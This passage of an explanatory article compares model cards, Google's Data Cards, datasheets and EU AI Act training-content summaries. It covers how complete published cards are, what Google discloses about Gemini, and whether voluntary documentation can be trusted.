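- **Quantitative analyses:** the test results, broken down by the factors above.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

Breaking down results by group is central to the proposal, because a model can score well overall but perform poorly for one group. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of characteristics, since a model that works well for women and for older people may still work poorly for older women.

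| | Model card | Data Card |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A trained model | A dataset |
| Readers | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people the model affects | People who use or review the data and can get technical help |
| Main questions | What is the model for, how often is it wrong, and for whom? | Where did the data come from, who selected and labelled it, and why? |
| Time of writing | At release, with an update for each new version | While the team plans and builds the dataset |

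### Tracing an error back to the data

One of the two sample cards in the 2018 paper describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that further training on pictures of older men might help. But the card's entry on training data only names the dataset and the portion used, so a reader can't tell whether the model was trained on few pictures of older men.

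The Data Card for Google's image dataset with age and gender presentation labels has this sort of information. Suppose a team trains a model on that dataset to find people in photographs, and the model card shows that the model misses older people more often than others. According to the Data Card, which Pushkarna and colleagues reprint, labellers marked only 9,023 boxes as "older", or 2% of the total. Google's team had picked the images at random from those known to contain people, so groups that were rare in the source images were also rare in the dataset.

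The card's details about the age labels are also a reason to be careful with the comparison. The labellers, paid workers in India, were told to choose the older category when they couldn't decide between two, so some of the "older" people may be middle-aged. The many "unknown" age labels add to the uncertainty. The team might collect more pictures of older people, but it should also check whether the labels have distorted the gap.

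Nobody could have found the gap from the Data Card alone, because a model can work well for a group that makes up 2% of its training data, or badly for one that makes up half. Readers can find the problem in the model card and then use the Data Card to decide where to look for the cause.

Pushkarna and colleagues designed the Data Card template to connect with model cards. One section is for producers to list models that have used the dataset, with their results and links to their model cards. The overview section is meant to be short enough to copy into a model card, with a link back to the full Data Card. An investigator could then follow an error from a model to its data, or find other models with the same weakness.

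### Who developed what

Some of the same people also worked on both formats. Andrew Zaldivar co-wrote both papers and helped write the Playbook. Parker Barnes, who co-wrote the model cards paper, also co-wrote the 2020 Data Card that Pushkarna and colleagues cite as their first public one. When they announced the Playbook, Pushkarna and Zaldivar thanked two other model cards co-authors, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, for championing the work.

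Nine people proposed model cards in the original 2018 paper. Eight had Google email addresses, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. Google's own account is a little confusing, because Dixon and Terry wrote in 2023 that PAIR and Google Cloud had developed model cards, but the paper's byline mentions neither team. Dixon and Terry may have meant later work on the format inside Google.

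The datasheet is one of two older formats for documenting datasets. Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, borrowing the name from electronics, where manufacturers publish the tested characteristics of each component. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting model tests, describes datasheets as documenting how people built a dataset and what they intended it for. Data Cards contain much of the same information, but Pushkarna and colleagues regard datasheets as a longer form. They mainly contributed the layered layout and the methods for adapting questions to different readers.

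Bender and Friedman, also in 2018, proposed data statements for language datasets, which record whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. This matters because a system trained on one community's speech or writing may not work for another's. Mitchell and colleagues suggested publishing a datasheet or data statement alongside a model card, so the idea of pairing dataset and model documentation is older than Data Cards.

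### Who has adopted the format

The clearest examples of Data Cards in use come from inside Google. Teams that worked directly with the researchers used them, and other employees who came across finished cards made their own without being told to. Pushkarna and Zaldivar also describe a group managing health data that used the Playbook to interview the people who would rely on its documentation. The group voted to drop routine questions, kept the ones specific to its data, and added them to its existing records rather than making a separate set of cards.

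Outside Google, the best-documented adopter of Data Cards is GEM, a project that tests how well AI systems generate language. According to Pushkarna and Zaldivar, the GEM team used activities from the Playbook to improve its documentation and built a form around the three depths of question. It published the results with Google's card builder, which turns a text file into an interactive card. GEM therefore used the Data Cards format itself, though this account comes from the format's makers.

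Other examples of adoption are weaker. Pushkarna and colleagues write that organisations sought to adopt "similar constructs" after their first card came out, and cite GEM, Hugging Face and the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Center's post "Enabling AI with Data Cards" came out in September 2021, before the paper or the Playbook. The Center evidently used the name, but the paper doesn't describe its cards or report how many it made.

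Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models and datasets, calls the page describing each dataset a "dataset card". Its guide to writing these cards dates from 2021, so it can't be based on the 2022 paper by Pushkarna and colleagues, which cites it. The earlier Google card might have influenced the guide, but the dates alone don't show that. Hugging Face's cards are better seen as an example of the general idea, along with datasheets and model cards, than as an adoption of Google's template.

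### How completely people fill in cards

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from public repositories. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked datasets from four of them, including 25 from Hugging Face, against a list of items that documentation should cover. Very few datasets had documentation that covered more than half of the items. Hugging Face had the highest average, but the differences between repositories were small.

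*AdaQE-CG* (2026) compared data cards with model cards for generative AI and found the data cards considerably more complete. The data cards covered technical matters well, such as the data's structure and collection, but contained much less on privacy, law, ethics and limitations. The model cards contained almost nothing on safety or ethics, and few performance results, even though reporting them is a model card's main purpose.

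The largest count concerns AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and found dataset information for 38,542 of them, or 39%. The share was 65% for models that cited a research paper and 35% for the rest. Software generated these lists, and it may have missed some information that was in an unexpected place. Four people checked 500 model cards by hand for *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) and found one that named its training dataset in the general description instead of the proper section.

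Smaller studies of model cards are more favourable, at least about the technical content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and how its makers measured performance. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behaviour. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 cards for popular models explicitly covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The median length of those 18 cards was over 1,000 words, about twice that of popular cards in general, so the rest are probably less thorough.

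These studies suggest that people document what they built more readily than what could go wrong with it. They can't show whether Google's template gets better answers, because they don't compare it with other formats.

### What Google discloses about Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* indexes the company's published cards, from those for the first Gemini models to the October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the fullest account of training data for the Gemini 3 generation. It lists broad categories: public datasets, material from web crawlers, licensed data, user data and AI-generated synthetic data. The company presents this card as more informative than earlier ones.

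Later cards in the family mostly refer back to the Gemini 3 Pro card. A reader looking for the training data in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has to go to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), then the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, then the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, and finally the Gemini 3 Pro card. This avoids repetition, but the reader can't tell what data Google added along the way. The Gemini 3 Flash card also misnames the model it refers to as "Gemini 3 Pro Image". This looks like text copied from another card, a mistake the Data Cards researchers had warned about.

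None of these entries for Google's best-known models leads to a Data Card, although the company's researchers designed a way to connect a model's documentation to its data. Cards for individual datasets would be hard to write for a model trained on much of the web, but Google could still write them for the smaller collections it uses to refine or test a model.

### What the EU requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to publish a summary of the training content for any new general-purpose AI model they offer in the EU. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

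Companies have to use the template to report the rough amount of text, images, audio and video in their data, and its sources. They have to list large public datasets and the most relevant web domains they crawled, and state whether they used licensed, private, user or synthetic data. They also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. One purpose of the template is to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work.

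Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Its first version is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model reached the EU market. In the form's entry for large public datasets, Google writes that they come from the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It gives much the same answer for web domains, and names no dataset or domain. Google does disclose that it trains models on users' chats with its Gemini apps and that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data.

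A post on a Korean developers' forum, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), reports that Google chose the top size bracket for every medium, including more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The bracket has no upper limit, so it reveals little about the true amount.

Neither the template's questions nor Google's answers mention Data Cards, and the summary serves a different purpose. It covers all of a model's training content in one document and need not say who labelled the data or why anything was left out. Even a summary that named every dataset wouldn't explain why a model makes more mistakes with older people.

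Google's summary is fairly typical. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first tried on five of them in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By early December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and graded 64, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Gemini 3 Pro got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+.

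AIAL also lists 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find, including 14 from Google. The list is preliminary and may be too long. For example, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google names as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family and presumably considers covered.

### Can voluntary cards be trusted?

Companies can decide what to put in their own Data Cards and model cards, which is the obvious objection to both. Mitchell and colleagues largely conceded this, writing that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity and doubting that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. Their template lets companies withhold details of training data, and their second sample card, for a toxic-comment detector, describes the training data as proprietary. They also recommended outside audits.

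Companies can also choose when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, and Fortune reported that AI governance experts saw this as an apparent breach of the company's promises to governments. Google said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It later published a six-page card, and one expert called the card's information on safety tests "meager".

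Pushkarna and colleagues reply that incentives and required content can improve cards, and that industry-wide standards would make them easier to compare. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, offers some evidence that incentives could help. It found that the cards had a moderate effect on model downloads. This gives little-known developers a reason to write cards, but it is probably a weaker reason for Google, whose products already have a large audience.

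The EU summaries partly test the other two conditions, since the content is mandatory and every developer fills in the same form. Pleias, a French developer, got A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative got A and A+, while one of Microsoft's got D and F. The form allows useful answers but doesn't guarantee them. Some developers may also have less to lose by naming their sources. The reply doesn't mention the need for someone with the power to reject a vague answer. The EU's AI Office has had that role only since August 2026, and AIAL reports that the office is now investigating compliance, with fines possible.

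Machine-readable formats could supply part of the missing standard. In 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, which gives datasets a common set of fields that software can read. A search tool can then compare licences or sizes across thousands of datasets, which is hard when each team has reworded its own template. But it is easier for software to check that a field is filled in than to judge whether the text is informative. Most of the AI bills of materials had no dataset information, even though they were machine-readable too.

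A common standard for data cards and model cards is still at the proposal stage. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a September 2025 draft that has one template for datasets and another for models, with extensions for particular cases.
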